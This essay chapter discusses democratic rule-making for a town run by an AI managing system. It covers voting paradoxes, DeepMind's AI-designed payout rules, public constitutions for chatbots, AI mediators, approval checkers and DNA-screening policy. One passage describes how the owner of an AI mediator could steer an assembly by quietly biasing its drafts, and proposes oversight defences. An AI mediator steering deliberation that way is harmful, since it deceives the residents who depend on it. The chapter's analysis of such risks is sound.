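Groups A and C prefer the clinic to the park, A and B prefer the park to the studio, and B and C prefer the studio to the clinic. Each of these votes is won by two to one. Whichever project the town builds, two-thirds of the residents would have preferred the same alternative.

If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, whoever sets the order also picks the result, because the option left for the second vote always wins. If the first vote is between the clinic and the park, the town gets the studio. If it is between the park and the studio, the town gets the clinic, and if it is between the studio and the clinic, the town gets the park.

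In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that a cleverer way of counting rankings cannot remove the difficulty. Suppose there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order. No rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a consistent ranking for the whole group while also meeting these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's choice between two options depends only on how people rank those two.
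- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Tacchetti and colleagues also note that a voting system that uses only rankings will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences unless it restricts the options, has a dictator or allows cycles.

Voting cycles cannot occur if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to her own favourite. If three equal groups want the clinic to get 10, 30 and 50 workshop hours, then 30 beats any other number by at least two to one. So the town can avoid many cycles by voting on amounts, although the amounts it chooses separately may add up to more hours than it has. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to quadratic voting, which counts how strongly people feel but is vulnerable to deals and false accounts. The theorem still applies to Benanav's criteria, since replacing the three groups in the earlier table with energy,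 free time and quiet produces the same cycle.

### Options and rules that AI designs

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* suggests that advanced AI tools draft a wide range of policies that stay within environmental and social limits. Citizens would debate the policies, perhaps in assemblies, and everyone would then vote on them directly. Caps on energy and materials, including "compute budgets" for AI, would first limit how much there was to divide. The proposal comes from researchers who want rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth, but a town that wanted growth could use the same procedure.

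Having an AI draft the options would save residents a lot of work, since few of them could draft a feasible energy plan, but it would also give the AI considerable power. In the town's three-way cycle, the clinic would win if the AI left the studio off the ballot, and the park would win if it left off the clinic. Albert and Hahnel face a similar problem in a scenario where everyone votes on five finished plans. The town could reduce the danger by letting residents add options and by having several independent systems draft the others.

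*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) reports the best-known experiment on AI-designed rules. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, mostly at the AI company DeepMind, had groups of four people play an investment game. In each of ten rounds, players received coins and chose how many to put into a common fund, which grew by 60 per cent before a referee paid it out. If the referee split the fund equally, a player got back only 0.4 coins for each coin she put in, so she did best by keeping her coins and sharing in what the others contributed. One player received ten coins a round, and the other three received between two and ten.

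The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, then trained an AI to design the payout rule that would win the most votes from these simulated players. New human players tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for the one they wanted to play under again.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Split the fund equally | 513 of 776 (66.2 per cent) |
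| Give each player what her own coins earned | 450 of 740 (60.8 per cent) |
| Pay by the fraction of her coins each player gave | 951 of 1,744 (54.5 per cent) |

The AI's rule was closest to the last of these, but it returned almost nothing to players who gave less than about half of their coins. When starting wealth was most unequal, it had no reliable lead over that rule, winning 47.4 per cent of the votes. The researchers also trained 61 people for about an hour as referees and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Koster and colleagues report that 63.3 per cent of players preferred the AI to these referees.

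A version of the AI trained with purely self-interested simulated players did worse. It paid mainly the three poorer players, who were enough for a majority, but the richest player stopped contributing and everybody suffered. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could still favour majorities over minorities, and they reject the idea that it supports "AI government". They see it as a way to develop policies for elected people to carry out. The voters in the experiment also had less power than the town's residents would need, because they chose between two rules and had no say in which two.

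*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studied a common pool that started with 200 units and could run out. A manager distributed units among four players, who chose how many to return, and the returned units grew by 40 per cent. When the manager shared the pool equally, only 5 per cent of games ended with all four players still taking part. When it gave players units in proportion to what they had just returned, 60 per cent of games lasted, but none with all four players still taking part, because anyone who once returned nothing received nothing afterwards.

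Under an AI manager, players' total gains were about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, with less inequality. The manager cut off people who returned nothing for a few rounds, then made them a generous offer to draw them back. The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitated the manager, rewarding contributors when resources are short and sharing more equally when they are plentiful. If the pool holds *R* units, the rule divides a fraction (*R*/200)²² of it equally and the rest in proportion to what each player last returned. The equal part is practically zero when the pool is half full, about a third when it holds 190 units and 80 per cent when it holds 198.

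*Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) has since extended this work to networks of overlapping pools, and again turned what the AI learned into rules that people can read. Its players were simulated, so the 2025 experiment remains the better guide to what people would accept. In that experiment, players earned slightly more under a retrained AI than under the simple rule, but the earnings were less equal. They clearly preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand. The researchers had explained that rule in detail but had told the AI's players only what it was designed to achieve, so the explanation may account for some of the preference. A town could still have good reason to choose the simple rule, because a resident who doubted her allocation could calculate it herself.

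## Citizens writing the rules: assemblies, public constitutions and AI mediators

Residents who can check how the town divides its workshop hours must still decide, in the basic rules, what the workshops may make. Some rules ban products, such as organisms that spread from person to person. Others require consent, for example to use a neighbour's face. A few protect rights that no majority can override. One such rule might require the managing system to heat every home, including that of a resident who campaigns against the council.

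A referendum is a poor way to write such rules from scratch. Few residents have thought about how closely a cartoon should be allowed to resemble a real person, and each has little reason to study the question when her vote is one of 100,000. Councillors have more time, but they may prefer rules that help them stay in office.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A *citizens' assembly* is a group of ordinary people chosen by lot to study an issue and recommend what to do about it. The organisers adjust the draw so that the members match the population in age, sex, district and other characteristics. Experts and campaigners brief the members, who question them and then discuss the evidence in small groups, usually over several weekends. The members then vote on their recommendations.

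The lottery keeps out people who would campaign for a seat, but it can also miss people with a rare experience. If one resident in a hundred has been the subject of a fake film, an assembly of 100 has about a 37 per cent chance of including none of them. The organisers can make up for this by calling such people as witnesses.

Governments can ignore most citizens' assemblies. The one that met in the Canadian province of British Columbia in 2004 was unusually strong, because the provincial government promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new voting system it recommended. Its 160 citizens and a chair spent several weekends learning about voting systems, held 50 public hearings and then voted 146 to 7 for a form of proportional representation. The government had also decided that the change needed 60 per cent of the referendum vote. In May 2005 it got 57.7 per cent, so the province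 kept its old system. The government let the proposal reach voters unchanged, but it had chosen both the assembly's topic and the threshold that defeated the proposal.

### Asking the public how an AI should behave

AI companies have tried quicker and cheaper ways to get rules from the public. In 2023 Anthropic worked with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, on a constitution for a chatbot. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes a list of principles and trains a model to prefer answers that fit them. In this case the principles came from 1,002 American adults, a sample that roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*).

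The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and off-topic statements, which left 275.

To choose among these, Huang and colleagues sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions, then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300. If 95 per cent of the large group and 40 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 78.5 per cent support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. A statement that 75 per cent of each group agrees with has less support overall but ranks higher, with a score of 0.56. The cut-off in the trial was 0.723, which a statement would reach if about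 85 per cent of each group agreed with it.

This protects a minority large enough to form its own group. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still describes the process as a kind of majority rule, and the arithmetic supports that. If people hurt by a fake film make up 1 per cent of each group, their opposition lowers a statement's score by only about 2 per cent, so a scoring rule can't protect them the way a right would.

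About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on helping people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories. Asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

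These tests did not directly measure how well either model followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that earlier work had not investigated this for individual principles. A town that adopted a rule would likewise still need to find out whether its managing system obeyed it. Huang and colleagues also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, and whoever makes those decisions holds much of the power over a constitution.

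Anthropic used the public's constitution for a research model. It also used one of the clauses to train a model it released, according to *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024).

In 2023, OpenAI chose ten outside teams from nearly 1,000 applicants and gave each $100,000 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. The teams tried video discussions, voting tokens and chatbots that asked people about their values. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that public opinion often changed, sometimes from one day to the next, and that people recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team found policies on divisive subjects, including vaccine information, that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Republicans and independents supported. OpenAI then set up a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its systems.

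That team's main trial, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers instead of writing rules. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four answers to each and explained the rankings. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. Researchers and AI models turned these disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest.

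This went further than the earlier grants because it led to changes in rules that OpenAI's products follow. But OpenAI did not show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The highest rules are the closest equivalent to the town's basic rules, so the public had the least influence over the rules that matter most here.

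*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a later OpenAI project, pairs disputed prompts with written scoring criteria so that others can inspect why participants preferred an answer. This would help residents challenge how a company had interpreted their views, though it would not oblige the company to change anything.

### An AI that drafts common ground

Rankings and votes leave out most of what happens in an assembly, where people hear objections and look for wording they can share. Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator for this and called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people who deliberated under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it on 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five. A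 round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

1. Each participant writes a private opinion.
2. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system holds a simulated election with these predictions and shows the group the leading drafts.
3. The participants rank the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
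4. The system revises the statement, and the participants vote again.

In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing a statement that the others preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so this result does not show that the AI would beat a skilled mediator.

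More importantly, the participants' own views moved towards agreement. The gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question widened by about eight percentage points, but it did not change when people read one another's opinions without a mediator. The minority made up 29 per cent of participants on average, and its views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms.

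The researchers also held an assembly of 200 people, representative of the British population, who met online for an hour a week over three weeks. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction on five of nine issues. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and no decision depended on it. DeepMind published the questions and the data.

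Agreement may be the wrong goal for people writing basic rules. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises the critic Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus. In practice, aiming for agreement risks producing vague rules. If three residents want to ban lookalike films and two want to allow them, all five might endorse a statement that the town should respect both creativity and dignity. The managing system could approve or refuse almost any film under that rule.

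The developers share part of this worry. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, warn that a mediator seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. They suggest building agreement in layers. A thousand people could sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The system could find common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. The whole town would need five layers. Residents could inspect the statement at every layer, which would be much easier than checking a summary of 100,000 opinions. Nobody has shown yet that this works with large groups.

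Another loss is that the participants never meet. People may be franker when they write in private, but they have less chance to build the trust they may need to accept the result. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. In an assembly of 100 people, the mediator could draft statements that members then debate in person.

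*Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on participants' behalf, because even with a faster mediator, people still have to read, write and come back. This could let the whole town take part, but assemblies exist partly so that members can change their minds after hearing a witness. A representative given only its owner's earlier views would have to guess how she would have responded to the testimony.

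### How much power the public received

Ovadya and colleagues grade these processes from L0 to L5 on their *Democracy Levels* scale by how much power an authority, such as a company or a government, hands over.

| Level | What the authority gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | A company writes its model's rules alone |
| L1 | It consults the public, then decides for itself | Meta's Community Forums on AI |
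| L2 | The public process produces a finished rule, which applies unless the authority changes or vetoes it by a procedure it set beforehand | An assembly writes the likeness rule, and the council has 30 days to veto it for stated reasons |
| L3 | It cannot veto the result, if the result is feasible | The town must adopt the assembly's rule |
| L4 | A binding process starts automatically when a stated condition is met | Meta's Oversight Board, when it rules on individual posts |
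| L5 | The public also controls when and how such processes run | Assemblies can call other assemblies and change their powers |

Ovadya and colleagues put Anthropic's public constitution at L1, with some hesitation. They think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had set criteria in advance for accepting or rejecting the public's principles, and L3 if it had promised to adopt them. By the same standard, OpenAI's 2025 trial is also L1, because its own reviewers decided which changes to make. The earlier grants were at most L1, since they mainly paid for methods. DeepMind's virtual assembly was not tied to any decision, so there was no power to transfer. British Columbia's assembly comes close to L3, because voters made the final decision on its proposal. The companies' trials from 2023 to 2026 got better at collecting opinions but did not move up this scale.

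A process can reach a high level without being democratic. The Oversight Board reaches L4 on individual posts, but Meta did not design it to represent the public, and its advice on general policy is only L1. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask whether participants are representative and well informed, whether outsiders can manipulate the process, and whether the authority can technically and legally bind itself. They warn that giving binding power to a poor process can commit everyone to a bad decision.

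They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders, when those outsiders cannot reasonably avoid its effects, and when enough is at stake to make the handover worthwhile. A rule about the colour of private bookshelves meets none of these conditions, but a likeness rule meets all three, because the neighbour cannot opt out of a film that other people watch.

### Who frames the question

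Even an L3 assembly answers only what someone asks it. In the Anthropic trial, the researchers removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was sensible for a chatbot, but it meant the public never voted on whether a company should build a model that could make such reports. OpenAI chose every prompt in its 2025 trial and acknowledges that its choice shaped the feedback. In the town, a council could ask an assembly how the managing system should record consent, and so avoid asking whether one system should run the only film studio.

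The best reply is to let citizens choose the topics as well. The German-speaking community of Belgium has done this since 2019. A permanent council of 24 citizens, chosen by lot, picks subjects for separate citizens' assemblies. The regional parliament has to debate the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. The citizens control much of the agenda but cannot bind the parliament, so this arrangement does not fit neatly on the scale of levels.

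Participants can also widen a question by adding their own statements. Huang and colleagues started their Polis vote with 21 sample statements, seven of them from Anthropic's constitution, but participants' statements soon outnumbered these. The samples are therefore a small problem compared with the removal of statements. The town could reduce the removal problem by publishing every removal with a reason and letting the assembly restore any statement it wanted.

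### Who builds the mediator

Suppose the company that owns the managing system also supplies the assembly's mediator. The company would prefer a likeness rule that keeps its studio busy. It could adjust the model that writes the drafts so that none of them included a strict ban, and it would not need to falsify any votes. The members would choose honestly from the drafts they were given. Tessler and colleagues took no special steps in their 2024 study to make the drafts cover the full range of views.

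They did look for accidental bias. The data did not show that groups were more likely to move towards the side their statements favoured. This is reassuring about the system they built, but little evidence about a mediator whose owner wants a particular result. Their measure also placed each statement on a line between agreeing and disagreeing, so it could miss a bias that left out an alternative.

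In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues propose some defences. The system could show each member how it expects her to rank the drafts and let her correct the prediction. Other AI models could criticise the statements and help people find flaws. The town could supplement these defences by running a second supplier's mediator on the same opinions and letting members write their own drafts. If the two mediators produced different rules, the assembly would know that the mediators had caused the difference. These measures would make steering hard to hide, provided the second supplier was independent. Where one managing system runs everything, the assembly would be safer using human mediators for its most important rules.

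### Weeks of meetings and daily products

British Columbia's assembly took most of a year, but the town's managing system receives a new request every second. Tessler and colleagues describe a much slower, careful consultation in which patients, doctors and others in the United States helped redesign the formula that allocates kidneys for transplant. Doctors and patient groups praised the result, but the process took 20 years.

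Ovadya and colleagues answer that democratic processes need not be slow if people invest in better ones. The AI mediator's speed partly supports this claim. It writes in seconds what takes a person several minutes, but assemblies spend most of their time learning and arguing. A stronger answer is that basic rules do not have to change as fast as products. A rule that protects any person viewers can recognise applies equally to a film, a game and a talking hologram that nobody has invented yet.

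Some products will still raise questions that no rule covers. An L4 arrangement could automatically call a standing panel whenever the managing system received a new kind of request, and hold back release until the panel ruled. For the film, a two-week delay would do its maker very little harm. For a new bacterial treatment, the same delay could harm a sick person, but release without a ruling could harm his neighbours. The assembly would have to decide in advance which risk the town should take while it waits for a ruling.

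Frequent changes in public opinion are another reason not to consult people daily, because a rule that followed every change would give nobody time to rely on it. In one of OpenAI's grant projects, a clause calling for regular updates as new issues arose won 85 per cent support on average, which suggests that many people would accept a fixed timetable.

### A rule for the film

An assembly of 100 residents might hear from the woman who wants the film, her neighbour, a comedian and a lawyer, and then write something like this:

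1. The managing system may not release a film in which people who know a living person would recognise her face or voice, unless she has agreed to that film.
2. Film-makers may criticise or mock people in public office for what they do in office, without their consent, if the film carries a label.
3. Nobody may make a sexual film of a real person without her consent, even to watch alone.
4. A dead person's family controls the use of her likeness for ten years.

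The first clause would stop the managing system from releasing the resident's film, because her neighbour has not agreed to it. The resident could still have it made and watch it at home. Some members would think that too generous, and others would object that the third clause lets the town police private fantasies. If the rule depended on whether strangers would recognise the neighbour, it would protect only famous people. The ten years in the last clause are an arbitrary compromise. California law, by comparison, lets heirs control some commercial uses of a dead celebrity's likeness for 70 years.

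### Who could change the rule

If a simple majority of residents could amend the rule, fans of lookalike films could outvote the few people depicted in them. A council with that power might delete the exception for mocking people in office. If the council had to be unanimous, a single member could stop it from correcting a mistake. The usual compromise is to require a larger majority, such as two-thirds, but then just over a third of voters can keep a rule that everyone else thinks foolish.

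The amendment procedure also needs to be at least as hard to change as the rights it protects. Suppose the town requires two-thirds of the vote to change the likeness rule but only half to change the amendment procedure. A group with 51 per cent could first lower the threshold for changing the rule to half and then repeal it.

Ireland shows that strict rules can still change. Only a referendum can amend its constitution, which had banned nearly all abortions since 1983. An assembly of 99 citizens and a judge studied the ban from 2016 to 2017 and recommended replacing it. A parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and in May 2018, 66.4 per cent of voters chose to repeal the ban. The process took about a year and a half from the assembly's first meeting to the referendum, and politicians could have stopped it.

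The town could protect some clauses more strongly than others. The council could change the ten-year period by an ordinary vote. Removing the need for consent or the exception for satire could require a new assembly, a delay of several months and then approval by two-thirds of voters in a referendum. The rule could also come up for review every ten years and stay in force during the review, so that the neighbour would keep her protection even if an assembly ran late. The managing system could point out problems and suggest wording, but it would have no vote. Lazar and Pascal similarly hold that AGI may require people to rethink the institutions of constitutional democracy, and that only the people can legitimately do this.

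None of these procedures would help if the system's owner could rewrite its instructions at will. The town would need technical control over any changes, perhaps by requiring the council and a court to authorise each one separately.

The rule's effect could change without an amendment. OpenAI found that how the Model Spec is applied depends partly on which model applies it. If the town replaced its managing system, the new one might apply a different standard for when people would "recognise" somebody. Before switching, the town could have both systems judge the same few hundred old films and ask a panel of residents to rule on every film where the results differed.

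## Approving what people describe

However carefully residents write a rule, somebody has to apply it to requests they never imagined. Suppose a man with a bad stomach asks the managing system for something living that he can grow in his kitchen and drink every morning. The system has to interpret his request, check it, and then approve or refuse it. The request can pose four problems: his description may be ambiguous, the product may be forbidden, it may harm other people, or it may be harmless when one person asks for it but harmful when thousands do.

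### A drink for a bad stomach

His request could mean a pot of yoghurt, a bacterial strain that shops already sell, or a new bacterium that the system would design for his gut. If the system assumes he means yoghurt, he may get only what he could have bought. If it assumes he means the new bacterium, it takes a risk he never asked for. It could ask him, but three questions about every request would mean 300,000 questions a day across the town. A sensible compromise is to ask whenever the checker might approve one reading and reject another, and to guess details that don't affect approval, such as the colour of the jar. Yoghurt would pass easily and a new bacterium might not, so the system should ask which he wants.

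The system should then check the detailed specification of what it intends to build, because the wording of a request is a poor guide to its danger. A filter for alarming words would block a gardener's request for something to kill slugs but miss a politely worded request for a poison.

Suppose he wants the new bacterium, and the town's basic rules forbid organisms that spread from person to person. The town could write that ban as a list of named organisms. A list is quick to check, and two checkers will nearly always agree, but a new bacterium won't be on it. A general ban on organisms "likely to spread" would cover new ones, but somebody would have to estimate the likelihood and decide how high is too high to allow.

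The bacterium might be allowed under the ban and still hurt someone. The man shares his kitchen with a woman whose medicine weakens her immune system, and a culture that is safe for him could put her in hospital. He didn't mention her because he doesn't know about the medicine. The managing system could find out from her medical records, but it would then be reading her records to assess a culture he wants for his breakfast. To predict harm to other people more accurately, a checker needs to know more about them.

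Now suppose the culture makes a little antibiotic, some of which goes down the drain, and the sewage works can cope with 2,000 such jars before resistant bacteria start to thrive in the lake. The jars are identical, so a checker that considers each request separately will keep approving them past that limit. The checker needs a running total to catch the problem. Once the limit is reached, the town has to decide who goes without, perhaps by lottery or by putting the sickest first. That decision is about priorities rather than safety, and the managing system may have no right to make it.

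### Four approval rules

The town could let residents build what they like and pay for any harm afterwards. This adds no burden to the great majority of requests, which hurt nobody. But it can fail because, as the economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984, people take too little care if they can't afford to pay for the harm they cause, or if nobody is likely to sue them. Suppose the man owns $10,000 and his culture has one chance in a thousand of doing $1 million of damage. On average it does $1,000 of damage, but he pays only $10, because he can never lose more than $10,000. He therefore has no financial reason to buy a $100 lid that would remove the danger, even though it would prevent $1,000 of damage on average. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would charge him more without the lid. Having to pay may also deter people less in a town where they get most things free.

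An automatic check against written rules gives everyone the same answer within seconds, before any harm occurs. It works well for products that have been made many times, because people have learned what can go wrong with them and written it down. It works poorly for new kinds of product, and it can only use the facts it has.

The system could also notify the people a request would affect and let them object. Planning authorities often do this before they allow a large extension. The woman in the shared kitchen could mention her medicine herself, or object without giving a reason, and the system would not have to read her records. But this works only if the system can tell who will be affected, and nobody could identify in advance the person who would have caught the bacterium on a bus. People also stop reading notices if they get too many. If every request in the town went to ten neighbours,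 each resident would receive ten notices a day. Sending notices for only one request in a hundred would reduce that to about one every ten days.

The town also has to decide what effect an objection has. If an objection is a veto, the neighbour can stop a film that uses her face, but a mayor could also stop a film about his expenses. This is why the assembly's likeness rule needed an exception for mocking people in office.

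The last rule requires a licence from a regulator run by people, such as a medicines agency. The regulator can order tests, question the applicant and consider risks that no written rule covers. But it is slow, and it has a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames it when a treatment it approved kills people, while patients who would have recovered with a treatment it delayed may never know.

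The right rule for a request depends mainly on whether the town can undo the result, how many people it could affect, and how bad the worst case would be.

| Request | Can the town undo it? | Whom could it reach? | Worst plausible case | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelf | Yes | The household | It falls on someone | Build freely, pay for harm |
| Solar panels | Yes | The house and those beside it | A fire | Automatic check, then an inspection |
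| House by the lake | At a cost | Neighbours and swimmers | A polluted lake | Automatic check of the design, and notice to neighbours |
| Film with the neighbour's face | Not after release | Every viewer, but one person suffers | Lasting humiliation | Notice to the neighbour, who must agree |
| New bacterium | Perhaps never | People nobody can name in advance | An epidemic | Licence |

The worst case should count for more than the average one when the town can't undo a mistake. If one bookshelf in 10,000 falls over, the town can pay for the injuries and use a better bracket next time, but it might not get a second chance with an epidemic.

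The town can also apply a lighter rule before release, as the assembly does for most films with its likeness rule. An automatic check might be enough for growing the bacterium in a sealed room, with a licence needed only to take it home. People could then try things out without waiting for permission, provided the seal held.

### What a 99 per cent checker gets wrong

Because residents make 100,000 requests a day, an automatic checker would have to handle most of them. It can make two kinds of mistake. A *false approval* lets a harmful request through, and a *false refusal* blocks a harmless one.

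Suppose 100 of the day's requests are harmful. The checker catches 99 per cent of these and wrongly refuses 1 per cent of the rest:

- It blocks 99 harmful requests and lets 1 through.
- It refuses 999 of the 99,900 harmless requests.

The checker therefore refuses 1,098 requests a day, of which only 99, or about 9 per cent, are harmful. It also lets 365 harmful builds through each year. Most refusals are wrong because harmless requests are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber all the harmful ones. A resident who learns that the checker is "99 per cent accurate" would probably expect nearly all its refusals to be right. Each resident would get three or four false refusals a year, and might reasonably start to ignore the reasons given for them.

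The town could change the threshold, which is how suspicious the checker must be before it refuses. The looser and stricter settings below are made-up examples of what the town might get.

| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests refused | Harmful builds a year | False refusals a day | Refusals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 90% | 0.1% | 3,650 | about 100 | 47% |
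| Middle | 99% | 1% | 365 | 999 | 9% |
| Stricter | 99.9% | 5% | about 37 | 4,995 | 2% |

Moving from the looser setting to the middle one prevents nine harmful builds a day and adds about 900 false refusals, or 100 for each harmful build prevented. Moving from the middle setting to the stricter one prevents 0.9 harmful builds a day and adds almost 4,000 false refusals, or about 4,400 for each harmful build prevented. Whether the stricter setting is justified depends on the product. A lookalike film that a dozen people watch probably does less harm than 4,400 false refusals, but a bacterium that spreads through the town does far more.

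So the town needs a different threshold for each kind of product. Let *H* be the cost of a harmful build and *R* the cost of a false refusal. If *p* is the chance that a request is harmful, refusing it costs less on average when

*p* > *R*/(*H* + *R*).

If a harmful film is 500 times as bad as a false refusal, the checker should refuse any film with more than about a 0.2 per cent chance of being harmful. If a harmful bacterium is a million times as bad, the threshold is about one in a million. No checker could be that sure about organisms nobody has grown, so an automatic rule would refuse them all. A licensing body could order tests that settle the doubt, so licensing might allow more new medicines than the checker would. Nobody can derive *H* and *R* from biology, so whoever chooses them sets part of the town's safety policy.

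The share of requests that are harmful matters as much as the threshold. If one solar panel design in five breaks the rules, 96 per cent of the same checker's refusals will be right, but if one DNA order in a million is dangerous, only about one refusal in 10,000 will be. A town could have people review the refusals, but when dangers are rare, they would spend nearly all their time clearing harmless requests. A low error rate also does not make a rare catastrophe acceptable. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* argues that a biosecurity system can work well 99.9 per cent of the time and still fail catastrophically because of one gap.

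### Solar permits and building plans

Automatic approval already works for some standard products. In the United States, a household that wants solar panels usually needs a permit from its city or county. With SolarAPP+, a contractor enters the specifications online, and the software checks them and immediately approves a design that complies with the code. According to *SolarAPP+ Performance Review (2024 Data)* (2026) by NLR, the government laboratory formerly called NREL, 861 installers submitted 37,393 permits through it in 2024. By the end of that year, 215 local authorities had fully adopted it and 49 were trying it. The software handled about 43 per cent of permits in the places that took part.

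A typical SolarAPP+ project finished permitting and inspection 12 business days sooner than a traditional one. NLR estimates that the software saved officials about 18,400 hours in 2024, or roughly half an hour per permit. Waiting time fell much more than work time because most applications spend longer in a queue than under review.

The available inspection results, though older, suggest that faster permits did not lead to more dangerous roofs. In data from seven authorities up to the end of 2021, NREL found that SolarAPP+ projects failed about 17 per cent of inspections, compared with 27 per cent for traditional projects, but it did not find a significant difference overall. For 2022, it reported that SolarAPP+ projects failed about 29 per cent less often. Contractors may have sent their simpler jobs through the software, so these results are better evidence that automatic approval did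 no harm than that it made installations safer.

These failures also show that approving a design is not enough. Even in the better group, about one in six inspections found a problem after the software had approved the plans. SolarAPP+ gives the inspector a checklist for comparing the roof with the approved design. A managing system that inspected its own work could repeat the mistake it made when it approved the design.

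NREL's *SolarAPP+ Pilot Analysis* explains that SolarAPP+ bases its checks on national model building, electrical and fire codes. Private standards organisations write these codes, and state and local governments adopt them, often with changes, so elected officials can change the rules for their area. The SolarAPP Foundation, which runs the software, decides how to turn the codes into questions that a computer can check. These decisions are less visible than amendments to a code, but a badly translated clause could lead the software to wrongly approve or refuse thousands of rooftop solar systems before anyone noticed.

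Building plans are harder to check because they come as drawings of thousands of different houses. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California's governor announced that the city and county would use AI software from Archistar. The software compares a plan with zoning and building rules and identifies problems before the applicant submits it to officials, who still decide whether to issue the permit. The state and local governments write the rules and can change them, while Archistar controls the software that reads the drawings. Wrongly flagging a problem does little harm here because the applicant can change the plan or ask an official, but it would do much more if the software made the final decision.

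### DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is the nearest real case to the stomach bacterium. Laboratories order stretches of DNA from specialist companies, many of which screen their orders voluntarily. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how suppliers such as his own check orders for sequences associated with pathogens, toxins or other dangers. If a supplier finds one, it investigates the customer and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. Investigating instead of refusing automatically is sensible when nearly all alerts are likely to be false.

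An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, wrote the common procedure based on US government guidance. Gammack calls it "largely an honor system", because a supplier that skips screening can win orders from one that doesn't. Suppliers that screen therefore have good reason to ask for regulation. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined scientists in calling for mandatory screening, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reported.

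The White House issued a stronger policy on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen orders, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised, with separate conditions for limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

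However, the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. The man with the bad stomach could order DNA with his own money from a supplier that serves only private customers, and no federal rule would require that supplier to screen him. The policy puts its strictest checks on people who already answer to a university and a funding agency. Many suppliers may screen everyone anyway, but the private buyer's neighbours would depend on the supplier choosing to do so.

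NIST, the federal standards institute, will write the technical standards and maintain both the list of worrying sequences and the method for identifying them. It will also probe suppliers and their screening systems for weaknesses. Experts can then update the list without waiting for Congress, which is useful because new threats appear faster than new laws. But changing this technical list can also change which experiments researchers may do.

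Presidents can change the policy more drastically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces how one executive order made voluntary guidance from 2010 a condition of federal funding, and how another reversed this in 2025. Another order could reverse the new policy too. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar have proposed the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would direct the Secretary of Commerce to write binding regulations. Only Congress could repeal that duty, though the Secretary could still revise the details.

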